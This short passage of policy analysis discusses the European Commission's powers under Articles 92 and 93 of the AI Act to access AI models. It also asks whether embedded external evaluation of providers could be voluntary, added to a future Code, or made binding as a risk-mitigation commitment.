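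Article 92 gives the Commission access to a model, but it probably doesn't let the Commission make a company host outside evaluators in its offices for months. Companies could agree to such embedded evaluation voluntarily, or the next version of the Code could include it. If a provider under investigation offered to host evaluators as part of its plan to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission could try to make that commitment binding under Article 93.
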